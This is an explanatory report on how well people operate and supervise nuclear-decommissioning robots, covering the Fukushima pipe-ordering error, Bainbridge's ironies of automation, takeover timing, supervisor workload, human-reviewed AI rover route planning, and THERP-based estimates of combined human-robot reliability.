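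The trainees first drove the robots in an open area. In a warm-up mission, they steered Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and into a tent-like structure, where they had to stack small wooden pieces into a slide and release a steel ball at the top. The light was poor, the view was narrow and the video lagged. The second mission simulated an accident. The operator had to hook a wire loop over a door handle, reverse the whole robot to pull the door open, and drive up a ramp into a room. There the operator had to use the robot to pick up an object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container, then do everything again in reverse.

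Three operators did the second mission, taking about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed help from a team member standing near the robot as a safety spotter, who would not be there in a real accident. The operators made many unnecessary movements as they tired. According to the report, the main obstacle was the demand on their attention, since they had to interpret poor images and control a complicated arm at the same time. The exercise involved only three newcomers and informal notes, so it is weak evidence of how KHG's experienced crews perform. It does show that even a robotics researcher is far from competent after a brief introduction.

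### Errors before the robot moves

People also make mistakes when they prepare a robot. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, has to remove melted fuel mixed with other debris from three reactors, about 880 tonnes in total according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). In August 2024, TEPCO had to stop an attempt to collect the first tiny sample from Unit 2 because of a mistake workers had made in manual work more than three weeks earlier.

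The robot was a telescopic device, which workers would push into the reactor's containment vessel with five numbered pipes. TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) explains how the pipes were put in the wrong order. On 27 July, contractors carried four of the pipes towards the device but left pipe 1 behind because they were close to their planned radiation dose for the day. They were anxious to leave and reported that all five were there. Their manager accepted the report and did not go to check because of the radiation. The next day, the crew threaded a cable through the four pipes. The manager then found the missing pipe, assumed it was pipe 2 without reading its number, and had the crew put it in fourth place.

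The pipes looked much alike, and workers in full-face masks could not always read the numbers marked on them. Operators in the remote control room could not see the numbers at all. TEPCO checked that the cable was in place but not that the pipes were in order. The crew had practised threading the cable, but always with the pipes already in the right sequence. Nobody had practised carrying the pipes, because that was considered general preparation.

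A final check on 22 August revealed the mistake before the device had passed the valve that seals the vessel. ABC News' *A robot's attempt to get a sample of the melted nuclear fuel* adds that the workers couldn't correct it within their time limit for radiation exposure.

No part of the control loop had failed, and a test of the device and its remote operators would probably have found no fault. Remote operation kept people away from the melted fuel, but some still had to work in radiation, and their hurry to leave contributed to the mistake. This is TEPCO's own account, and the company admits that it had no plan to check the work.

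TEPCO resumed its trial retrieval of fuel debris at Fukushima in September 2024 but soon stopped again because of trouble with the device's cameras, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). It restarted in late October and finished the first retrieval on 7 November, removing a piece about 9 millimetres long. A second retrieval, on 22 April 2025, removed about 0.187 grams, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025) by METI, Japan's industry ministry.

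The next machine is a robotic arm about 22 metres long, with a mass of 4.6 tonnes. It enters the vessel through an opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) explains that operators will move the arm by running programs tested on full-size mock-ups, rather than steering it by hand, and will compare camera pictures with a virtual model as it moves. They work a smaller two-armed manipulator by hand to change the arm's tools and cameras. The programs reduce the need to judge distances from a screen, but how well they work depends on how closely the mock-ups match the real vessel.

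Having learned from the problem with the pipes, TEPCO rehearsed installing the arm as well as using it, and practised recovering it in an emergency (METI, 2025). In tests, operators brought the arm back into its housing with all of its cameras off. If the tip jams, they plan to cut it off and recover the rest of the arm, which would end the investigation.

TEPCO (2026) traced a communications error to water in a connector. In July 2026, the company reported that the brake on one of the arm's joints would not release, even though the arm had passed its tests after maintenance to replace the joint drives.

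TEPCO began inserting the arm on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The work should take about half a year, starting with water jets that cut away rails and cables. TEPCO expects to collect more debris, probably several grams, in 2027. The two earlier retrievals collected about 0.9 grams in total. TEPCO does not plan large-scale removal, from Unit 3, before the 2037 financial year.

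### Measuring an operator's performance

Evaluators usually combine several measures, because each of them can mislead on its own.

| Measure | How evaluators obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | They time the whole task and its parts | A slow run may be a careful one |
| Errors and incidents | They count collisions, dropped objects, wrong commands, resets and requests for help | Nobody may notice a near miss; a count without the number of opportunities is not a rate |
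| Workload | Operators rate the task afterwards, or do a second small task at the same time | People forget, and get used to strain; the second task can itself cause errors |
| Situational awareness | Evaluators pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask where things are and what will happen next | The pause interrupts the work, and a real mission can't stop for questions |
| Qualification | Trainers assess the operator against set levels of competence | The result applies to one system, and skills fade |

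In NASA's Task Load Index, the best-known workload questionnaire, operators rate the task's mental, physical and time demands and their own performance, effort and frustration. The standard method for measuring situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed for pilots. The waste-store operator might be asked how far the robot is from the nearest barrel, which way its rear camera points, and whether it can still turn round in the aisle. If an operator can't answer these questions, luck probably explains a quick finish without a collision.

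Speed and accuracy have to be judged together. At the DARPA Finals, the WPI-CMU team chose not to rush, finished its first run with about 30 seconds left in the hour, and had no falls. CHIMP's operators aimed for a good time, and their robot fell. Two teams are too few to prove much, but JET's recruiters also put accuracy ahead of speed. They give mechanical technicians a part to make by hand within a tight time limit, and look for people who keep to the tolerances even if they don't finish.

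JET also qualifies operators in levels. Trainees at the lowest level work only under supervision. Operators at the next levels do routine jobs with progressively less supervision, and those at the top do advanced jobs and train others. An assessor can learn more from a record of these levels than from a certificate of attendance, provided that the people on shift are the people who qualified.

The conditions of a test matter as much as the measures. Any system will look better in a trial with a perfect link and a fresh operator than it would in real use. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning*, discussed below, mentions that a physical mock-up can offer camera views that the real site won't have. These views are useful for development, but an operator who has them during the final test may pass because of them. At Fukushima, a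 realistic test would also have included the masked workers who carried the pipes.

### Help from software

Software can take over part of a movement while the operator stays in charge. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025), an article from the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, calls this assisted operation. In the simplest form of assistance, the software keeps a tool moving along a straight line or within a plane. It can also steer the arm clear of obstacles or carry out stored actions, such as fetching a tool. The most advanced systems would have variable autonomy.

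The article also proposes a haptic digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and its workplace that sensors keep up to date and whose controls push back when the virtual arm touches something, such as a pipe. Trainees could practise on the twin with the real controls, which would help because a project usually has only one or two units of its robot. During a mission, the twin could also give the operator immediate feedback despite a delayed link, if it predicted contact correctly.

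Some tools that help operators avoid mistakes already exist. One laser cutter in Luckcuck's report lets the operator choose where a cut starts and ends, plans the path between, and can show a virtual run first. The laser fires only when it points at a reinforced plate, so a bad plan can't make it cut through the wall of the room. The British research centre MTC has built a glovebox robot, which it describes as a proof of concept, with touch feedback and a virtual trainer that uses the same controls.

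The 2025 article reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that assisted operation or a haptic twin reduces errors in real decommissioning. It also notes that both would make a system more complex and harder to validate. Old nuclear buildings are a particular problem for a twin because their drawings are often incomplete. The article cites an estimate that the work needed in a sealed cell can differ from the preliminary plan by up to 300%. If a pipe is missing from the twin, the operator feels free space where the robot is about to hit metal, which could be worse than having no haptic feedback.

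Regulations also limit such assistance. According to the article, those in the United Kingdom and most other countries often require the operator to have complete control of the machine throughout a job. Any assistance would therefore have to hand control back smoothly when it fails. A fair trial would compare the same operators on the same task with and without the assistance, and include runs in which the twin is wrong.

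## How well can a person supervise a robot that does most of the work?

An operator who drives the waste-store robot by hand knows roughly what it is doing because it moves only on command, whereas a supervisor has to find out what it is doing from a screen. If something goes wrong, the supervisor must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, take control, and get the robot back into a stable condition. Each step takes time, and the robot may keep moving while the supervisor responds.

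### The time a takeover needs

Suppose the robot has misjudged its position and is driving at 0.3 metres per second towards a barrel three metres away. It will hit the barrel in 10 seconds. The supervisor is filling in an inspection form and looks up after 5 seconds. The supervisor then takes 4 seconds to see that the aisle on the camera isn't the aisle on the map, 2 to decide to back away, and 3 to pick up the joypad and switch to manual control. The command takes another half-second to reach the robot, so it arrives after 14.5 seconds, 4.5 seconds after the robot hit the barrel.

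These figures are invented, and a real site would have to measure its own, but they show why a stop button is so useful. A supervisor who looks up after 5 seconds and presses it a second later stops the robot with about a metre to spare, less the braking distance, and can work out the cause afterwards. The button doesn't help a supervisor who looks up after 10 seconds.

Studies of shared control don't always include the time a person needs to take over. *AURA* (2026), a study of urban navigation, used 29 scenarios to estimate how often a person would have to take control. It first assumed that takeovers were instantaneous, which in its system meant 0.2 seconds of human control, and then tried takeovers lasting one, two and three seconds. With longer takeovers, the person stepped in less often but spent more time in control. Such figures help an employer estimate the person's workload, but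 they don't show whether a distracted person would be ready to take over.

Operators can need much longer to understand a situation than to reach for the controls. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. For processes that can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted the system to do it automatically. A robot standing on a flat floor can usually shut down this way, which is a big advantage over an aircraft, but shutdown may not be so simple for a robot holding a heavy load over a row of barrels.

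### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is best known for arguing that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases and little practice at the easier ones. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over in abnormal conditions.

Manual skill fades without use. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, overshooting and having to correct instead of bringing the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual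 work, which their successors would never acquire. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge cited other people's studies but reported no new experiment, and wrote mainly about continuous industrial processes, so some parts of the argument apply to robots better than others. Automation leaves a robot's supervisor with the hard cases, since a robot that can handle a clear aisle will call for help only when the aisle is blocked. It also takes away the supervisor's practice, but only if the robot rarely gets stuck, say twice a year. Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience, and a robot that gets stuck ten times a shift would keep its supervisor in practice in the same way.

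The argument is weaker where operators had little practice to lose. Germany's nuclear emergency crews, for example, don't drive robots through accidents every day, whether or not the robots have any autonomy. The argument is also weaker for a robot that can stop and wait safely. The site still needs a skilled driver, but the driver can be on call instead of watching the screen, and can take half an hour to understand the problem.

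### Attention, over-reliance and skill

Suppose a photograph shows a cut in a barrel, but the robot's software reports the barrel as sound. A supervisor who never looks at the photograph is not paying attention. A supervisor who looks at it but accepts the report because the software has been right for months is relying on the software too much. A third supervisor might spot the cut, take control of the robot to go back for a closer look, and hit a barrel while turning for lack of practice. An accident report that blamed all three failures on inattention would lead to the wrong remedy for two of them.

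Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Half an hour is not a fixed limit for every machine, though. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from partly automated cars. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, and studies disagreed about whether mental workload differed from that of manual driving.

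Over-reliance tends to follow a long run of success, and rest breaks won't fix it. A deeper problem, according to Bainbridge, is that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

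### Performance after the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of a task or also did a later stage of it, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data. The experiments had measured different things, so the researchers correlated rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that scores rose with each step up in automation, and −1 that they fell with each step.

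| Measure | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failures. Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rank correlations give the direction of an effect but not its size, so they cannot predict how many seconds slower a supervisor will be. Most participants were students.

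The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, and found that this change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. This suggests that people recover better if they still make some choices themselves, for instance if the software marks possible cuts and the inspector decides which barrels need a second visit. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, so the evidence is much weaker than the high correlation suggests.

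An experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues with a simulated robot arm appears to be the study in this group closest to robotics. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situational awareness.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged the lumberjack effect by testing it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The operators worked through procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make them worse at handling failures, and their situational awareness improved.

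Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the computer support kept working. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, and that its awareness test showed whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real, complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

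Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These benefits may not hold when the automation itself fails, which is different from a disruption.

A robot's supervisor has to deal with both hazards at the site and failures of the robot. If a barrel leaks while the robot is working properly, the supervisor is in much the same position as Jamieson and Skraaning's operators, and more automation may well help. If the robot gets lost, the supervisor is in a position closer to that of the participants in the experiments that Onnasch combined. An assessor who has tested how the supervisor responds to leaks therefore still knows little about how the supervisor would respond to a lost robot.

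### Watching a robot explore

Only a few experiments, some of them recent, have studied people who supervise mobile robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or failed to go on. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened.

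The researchers timed each intervention relative to the moment 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned failure point. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while people who knew robots gave it more time to solve the problem on its own.

Stepping in early wastes some of the robot's ability, but it is not necessarily a mistake. Beside a row of barrels, the more cautious supervisor might be the better one. The statistics may also overstate how certain the difference is, because the analysis seems to treat the 108 interventions as independent although they came from only 27 people. The experiment doesn't show how well a bored supervisor would do, because participants expected trouble in every tunnel. Each run also ended as soon as they intervened,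 so nobody had to bring the robot under control.

An experiment without human supervisors suggests that this last stage deserves more attention. In *Body and Soul* (2026), one AI model supervised another that controlled a robot. The supervising model intervened in all 11 tasks that the robot had completed alone but failed under supervision. In three of these, the correction missed the object and kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In a separate check of 35 failed actions that followed an intervention, the robot recovered from only 11. The supervising model usually intervened when the robot was in trouble, and the failures occurred in the correction or the handover that followed. People may fail differently, but a test that ends when the supervisor presses a button would not detect such failures in people either.

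### Passing control back and forth

In Chiou and colleagues' trials of variable autonomy, participants also drove the robot, by joypad or by clicking on the map. The operator, the software or both could switch between these two modes, depending on the trial. The software compared the robot's speed with the speed an ideal planner would achieve on the known map. If the robot was too far below that speed for long enough, and was not reversing, the software changed the mode, whoever was in control.

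In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a small maze and back. At set places, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made its autonomous navigation worse. At other places, they distracted the operator with ten cards, asking whether the two three-dimensional shapes on each card were the same. They told operators to give the cards priority.

In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through part of a university building to find hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each room, the operators had to mark their finds on a paper floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

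| Experiment | Who could switch modes | Average driving time (seconds) | Workload score (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 |
| Simulated robot | Operator or software | 374.2 | 33.2 |
| Simulated robot | Software only | 392.3 | 28.9 |
| Real robot | Nobody (joypad only) | 366.3 | 38.9 |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | Operator or software | 349.5 | 29.9 |

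The simulation seems to favour letting the software switch modes, but the participants had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier, so they had more practice by the time the software could help. When both the operator and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four people. So little help seems unlikely to have saved 44 seconds by itself.

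With the real robot, operators who could switch modes were significantly faster than those with only a joypad. Letting the software switch modes too brought no clear benefit over either arrangement. When some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, the software detected that the robot was not progressing towards its goal and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back. Runs averaged 15 switches when both the operator and the software could switch, and 9 when only the operator could. Collisions were rare in both experiments and did not differ significantly between arrangements, so the trials show more about speed and workload than about safety.

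Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, tested how much practice had affected these results by having 20 people repeat a simulated mission five times. Ten controlled all the switching themselves, and the other ten shared it with the software. Everyone first had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to pass an obstacle course without a collision. By the fifth run, both groups were about 10 seconds faster than on the first, finishing in roughly 281 seconds. One of the experimenters, who knew the system well, took 272 or 273 seconds.

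The participants were therefore still improving after about 75 minutes, and the study did not establish how much training is enough. Chiou and colleagues suggest tracking performance during training until it levels off. The two groups did equally well, which strengthens the suspicion that practice had made the software look better in the earlier simulation. The skilled experimenter let the robot drive itself about 60% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the participants. This difference may mean little because there was only one expert, but it fits the idea that part of the skill is knowing when not to use the autonomy.

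All of these runs were short, and participants in the training study knew to expect distractions and sensor noise. Nobody has yet shown how a supervisor of such robots copes with the first failure after weeks of uneventful shifts.

### One person, several robots

If a robot needs little attention, its owner will want one person to look after several. A simple formula uses neglect time and interaction time to give an upper limit on how many. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it ready to work unattended again.

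Number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If each barrel robot can work for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a supervisor can attend to nine others while the first is working, so the limit is ten. Engineers often call this limit the fan-out.

The formula leaves out the time needed to work out what a robot has been doing. If that takes a minute each time, the interaction time doubles to two minutes and the limit falls to five. Catching up also takes longer when a robot has been alone for an hour than when it has been alone for nine minutes, because more has usually changed.

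The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If each of the ten has one 10-minute emergency at a random time in an eight-hour shift, about one emergency in five will start while the supervisor is still busy with another. Robots that share software or a radio network can also fail together, which an average doesn't reflect. A site could allow ten robots if they all stop safely when they need help, because a second robot can wait while the supervisor helps the first. If a robot has to be rescued within seconds, one supervisor may not be enough even for two robots.

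### Approving a plan beforehand

People can also supervise a robot by checking its plan before it moves. Mars missions have to work this way because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive, according to the AI company Anthropic. NASA says that for 28 years human planners have studied the terrain, marked points for rovers to drive through, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan to the rovers.

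On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet, covering 210 and 246 metres. Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

NASA says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but people reviewed it and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The reviewers were useful because they had information that the planner lacked. A reviewer who sees only the planner's data can catch errors of reasoning, but will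 probably miss a hazard that the data doesn't show.

Two successful drives can't show how often reviewers would catch a bad plan. The engineers expect the method to halve planning time, and Anthropic lists less time spent on training as another benefit. But Bainbridge's argument implies that planners who only review routes will get less practice at plotting them, and may need more training to recognise a subtle mistake.

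Approval also doesn't cover everything the robot does afterwards. Perseverance itself steers around obstacles between the points. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a display that shows planners why the rover chose one path over another. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe onboard software that also makes scheduling decisions on the spot. As the rover becomes able to change more of its plan, its planners increasingly approve limits on its behaviour instead of a list of movements.

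In the waste store, a supervisor could study tomorrow's route for 20 minutes, run it in simulation and ask a colleague to check it. Someone watching the robot live might have 10 seconds to react. Approving the plan in advance is the better way to catch a route that passes too close to a damaged barrel. But the supervisor can't foresee an electrician walking into the aisle after the robot has set off, or a puddle forming overnight. After fifty good plans in a row, the supervisor can also start approving them out of habit. A store that changes little from day to day can rely mostly on approved plans, as long as the robot stops automatically when it meets something unexpected. In a collapsed building, the supervisor has much less information to check a plan against.

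### When supervision is only nominal

A supervisor who could never react in time still formally counts as a safeguard. Critics suspect that such supervisors are there mainly to take the blame. That is a fair description of the supervisor in the case of the robot and the barrel three metres away, whatever the supervisor's legal duties. But designers can change the conditions that make the job impossible.

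First, they can change the warning. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to take over and the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second, the robot must raise the alarm at least 4.5 metres plus its braking distance before the hazard. If its sensors reach only three metres, it has to drive more slowly or stop before alerting the supervisor. Stopping first is usually better in a waste store, because it gives the supervisor as much time as necessary and also helps if the communication link has failed.

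Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed alarm rules with a learned one. One fixed rule called the operator when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The learned rule came from 134 simulated missions and took account of how well the robot was likely to do alone and how much the operator's help had achieved in similar situations. In simulation and in a trial with a physical robot, the learned rule reduced unnecessary alarms and made exploration more efficient. It also supported novices better without worsening experts' performance.

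The researchers rewarded their software for exploring new areas and for asking for help when help was useful, but they list no reward for avoiding collisions. A robot that is making good progress may therefore not ask for help even when it is heading towards a fragile pipe. Anyone using the method near radioactive waste would have to account for the hazards in the rewards or, better, use a separate alarm with fixed limits.

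Designers can also make failures easier to see. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. If one wheel starts to drag, for example, the robot may stay on course by driving the other wheels harder. The supervisor sees a straight path until a motor fails. An alarm for unusually high motor effort would reveal the fault much earlier. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working, which is a good reason to test alarms at the start of each shift.

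To keep up manual skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge did not test this. But all the collisions in Chiou's training study happened while people were driving manually, so a supervisor should practise in an empty shed or a simulator before driving manually between barrels. Because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge pointed out how odd it is to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

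The display should always make clear who has control. Chiou and colleagues' software announced each switch with an alarm sound, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. Operators still fought the software for control, so knowing the mode was not enough. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should also give the reason for a switch, and that the operator should be able to refuse one in the middle of a manoeuvre. A message such as "no progress for ten seconds, take over driving?" would have let the person reading the hazard sign answer no.

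Guidance for assessors already covers some of this. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Considering human/machine interactions* calls for developers to identify hazards in the handover between person and machine, the situational awareness that handover requires and the training people need, but it sets no pass mark.

A site could test its supervisors by staging an unannounced fault with a dummy barrel, late in an ordinary shift. The assessor would time each step until the robot was stable again and compare the total with the time available. One drill won't give a failure rate, and staff who know that drills happen will be more alert than usual. But if the supervisor is too slow even then, the robot needs to stop on its own.

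## How can the combined reliability of person and robot be estimated?

Suppose the waste-store robot photographs every barrel and its software labels each one damaged or sound. The software passes 1 damaged barrel in 100, and a supervisor looking at the same photographs misses 1 in 10. Their combined miss rate is the product of these figures, 1 in 1,000, only if the software and the supervisor make their errors independently.

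That is correct only if the supervisor is no more likely than usual to miss a cut that the robot has missed. But both depend on the same photograph, so a bad one can mislead both.

### One dirty lens

Suppose a dirty lens has smeared the photographs of 200 out of 10,000 damaged barrels. The robot passes 80 of these 200 and only 20 of the other 9,800, so its error rate is still 1 in 100. The supervisor misses the damage in 160 of the barrels with smeared photographs and 840 of those with clear ones, which is still 1 in 10. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the supervisor will miss about 64 of the 80 barrels with smeared photographs that the robot passed, and one or two of the 20 with clear photographs. About 66 damaged barrels get past both, instead of the 10 expected from multiplying the two error rates.

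The multiplication used the wrong miss rate for the supervisor. An assessor needs the rate at which the supervisor misses cuts that the robot has already missed, which is 66% in this example. Testing supervisors on ordinary photographs would give the 10% rate instead.

The sum also assumes that a supervisor can only remove errors. In practice, supervisors sometimes overrule a robot that was right.

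### Human reliability analysis and dependence

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in a given task under given conditions. One of the best-known methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out its models and error figures for the nuclear industry.

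*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to apply the method. Analysts visit the plant, walk through the task with the staff and break it into steps. They draw a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, and take each step's error probability from the handbook. They then adjust these probabilities for conditions such as stress and poor displays, for the influence of one step on the next, and for the chance that someone will notice an error and correct it.

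For the waste-store supervisor, the steps might be opening the right photograph, seeing the cut and recording the right barrel number. If these fail 1%, 8% and 1% of the time, the probability of getting all three right is 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.99, or about 0.90, which could explain a miss rate of 1 in 10.

In THERP, dependence is the influence of one task on another. N is the probability of failing at a task when earlier tasks have no effect on it. If the previous task failed, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and increases N to match. The last column of the table shows the results of applying these rules to a robot that passes 1 damaged barrel in 100.

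| Dependence | Probability of failure after an earlier failure | If N = 0.1 | Damaged barrels that get past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Each rule is a weighted average of N and certain failure. At high dependence, certain failure has a weight of one half, so even a supervisor who never missed a cut when working alone would miss half of the cuts the robot had passed. The dirty-lens example falls between high and complete dependence.

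The weights are less exact than they look. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the weights never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from students who started up a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, the weight on certain failure ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from only one or two students who failed both actions, out of 12 to 16 who tried. The examples include only pairs in which at least one student failed both actions, which would tend to make dependence look strong. Dependence seemed weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display. This is slight evidence for giving the supervisor a different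 view from the robot's.

These rules describe human tasks, so applying them to a robot and its supervisor is an extension. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's more recent guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), also defines dependence only between two human failures. It describes three ways one failure can make another more likely. The first failure can change the situation, for example by leaving less time; the two tasks can share the same information or the same mistaken idea; or the tasks can compete for limited resources, such as staff or tools.

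All three have counterparts in the waste store. A lost robot leaves less time for a takeover, a supervisor who sees the label "sound" expects a sound barrel, and two robots in trouble may need the same supervisor. But robots can make mistakes that people rarely would, such as labelling a barrel with an obvious gash "sound". The supervisor would be more likely than usual to catch such an error, and none of THERP's five levels allows for that. The high-dependence rule is therefore a reasonable cautious assumption for a robot and supervisor who share a camera, but it is not a measurement of how such a pair performs.

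### A better robot and a less attentive supervisor

The supervisor's miss rate can also rise when the robot improves, because supervisors tend to pay less attention to a more reliable robot. Suppose a new robot passes only 1 damaged barrel in 1,000, and that its errors and the supervisor's are independent. If the supervisor still missed 1 cut in 10, 1 damaged barrel in 10,000 would get past both. If the supervisor instead missed half of them, 1 damaged barrel in 2,000 would get past both, so making the robot ten times more reliable would only double the reliability of the pair.

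The pair can even become less reliable when the robot improves. If the old robot's supervisor missed only 1 cut in 20, 1 damaged barrel in 2,000 got past both. If that supervisor trusts the new robot so much that they stop looking at the photographs, the figure rises to 1 in 1,000. A manufacturer's claim that its new robot makes a tenth of the errors is therefore little guide to the pair's reliability until someone has measured the supervisor's error rate again.

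### Inspecting a gas tank with and without robots

*Risk-based Performance Assessment from Fully Manual to Human-Robot Teaming* (Yang, Demichela and colleagues, 2024) puts person and robot into one calculation for a real inspection job. It compares two ways of carrying out the ten-yearly check of the welds inside a 5,000-cubic-metre spherical tank that stores liquefied petroleum gas. In the manual version, workers build scaffolding inside the tank, polish the welds, and look for cracks with magnetic liquid and ultraviolet light. In the other, one robot polishes the welds and a second magnetises them and looks for cracks. When the second robot detects a crack, it stops and raises an alarm, and a technician outside the tank confirms or rejects the detection.

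The researchers interviewed technicians, watched both kinds of inspection, and divided the manual one into 50 subtasks and the one with robots into 45. They estimated human error with CREAM, another human reliability method. CREAM starts from a basic probability for each type of error, such as 7% for failing to observe something and 20% for a faulty diagnosis. It multiplies these probabilities by factors for nine working conditions, including training and available time, which five experts rated. Software then combined the steps into event trees, in which one failure could force or rule out later ones.

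With robots, the risk of accidents to workers was about a fifth of the manual figure, counting both probability and severity. Falls from the scaffolding had been the largest risk, and the robots made the scaffolding unnecessary. Delays became more likely but shorter, so the expected delay fell. The probability of a wrong inspection result, however, rose from 1.5% to 3.4%. (One passage gives 0.16% for the robots, which doesn't fit the article's own comparison.)

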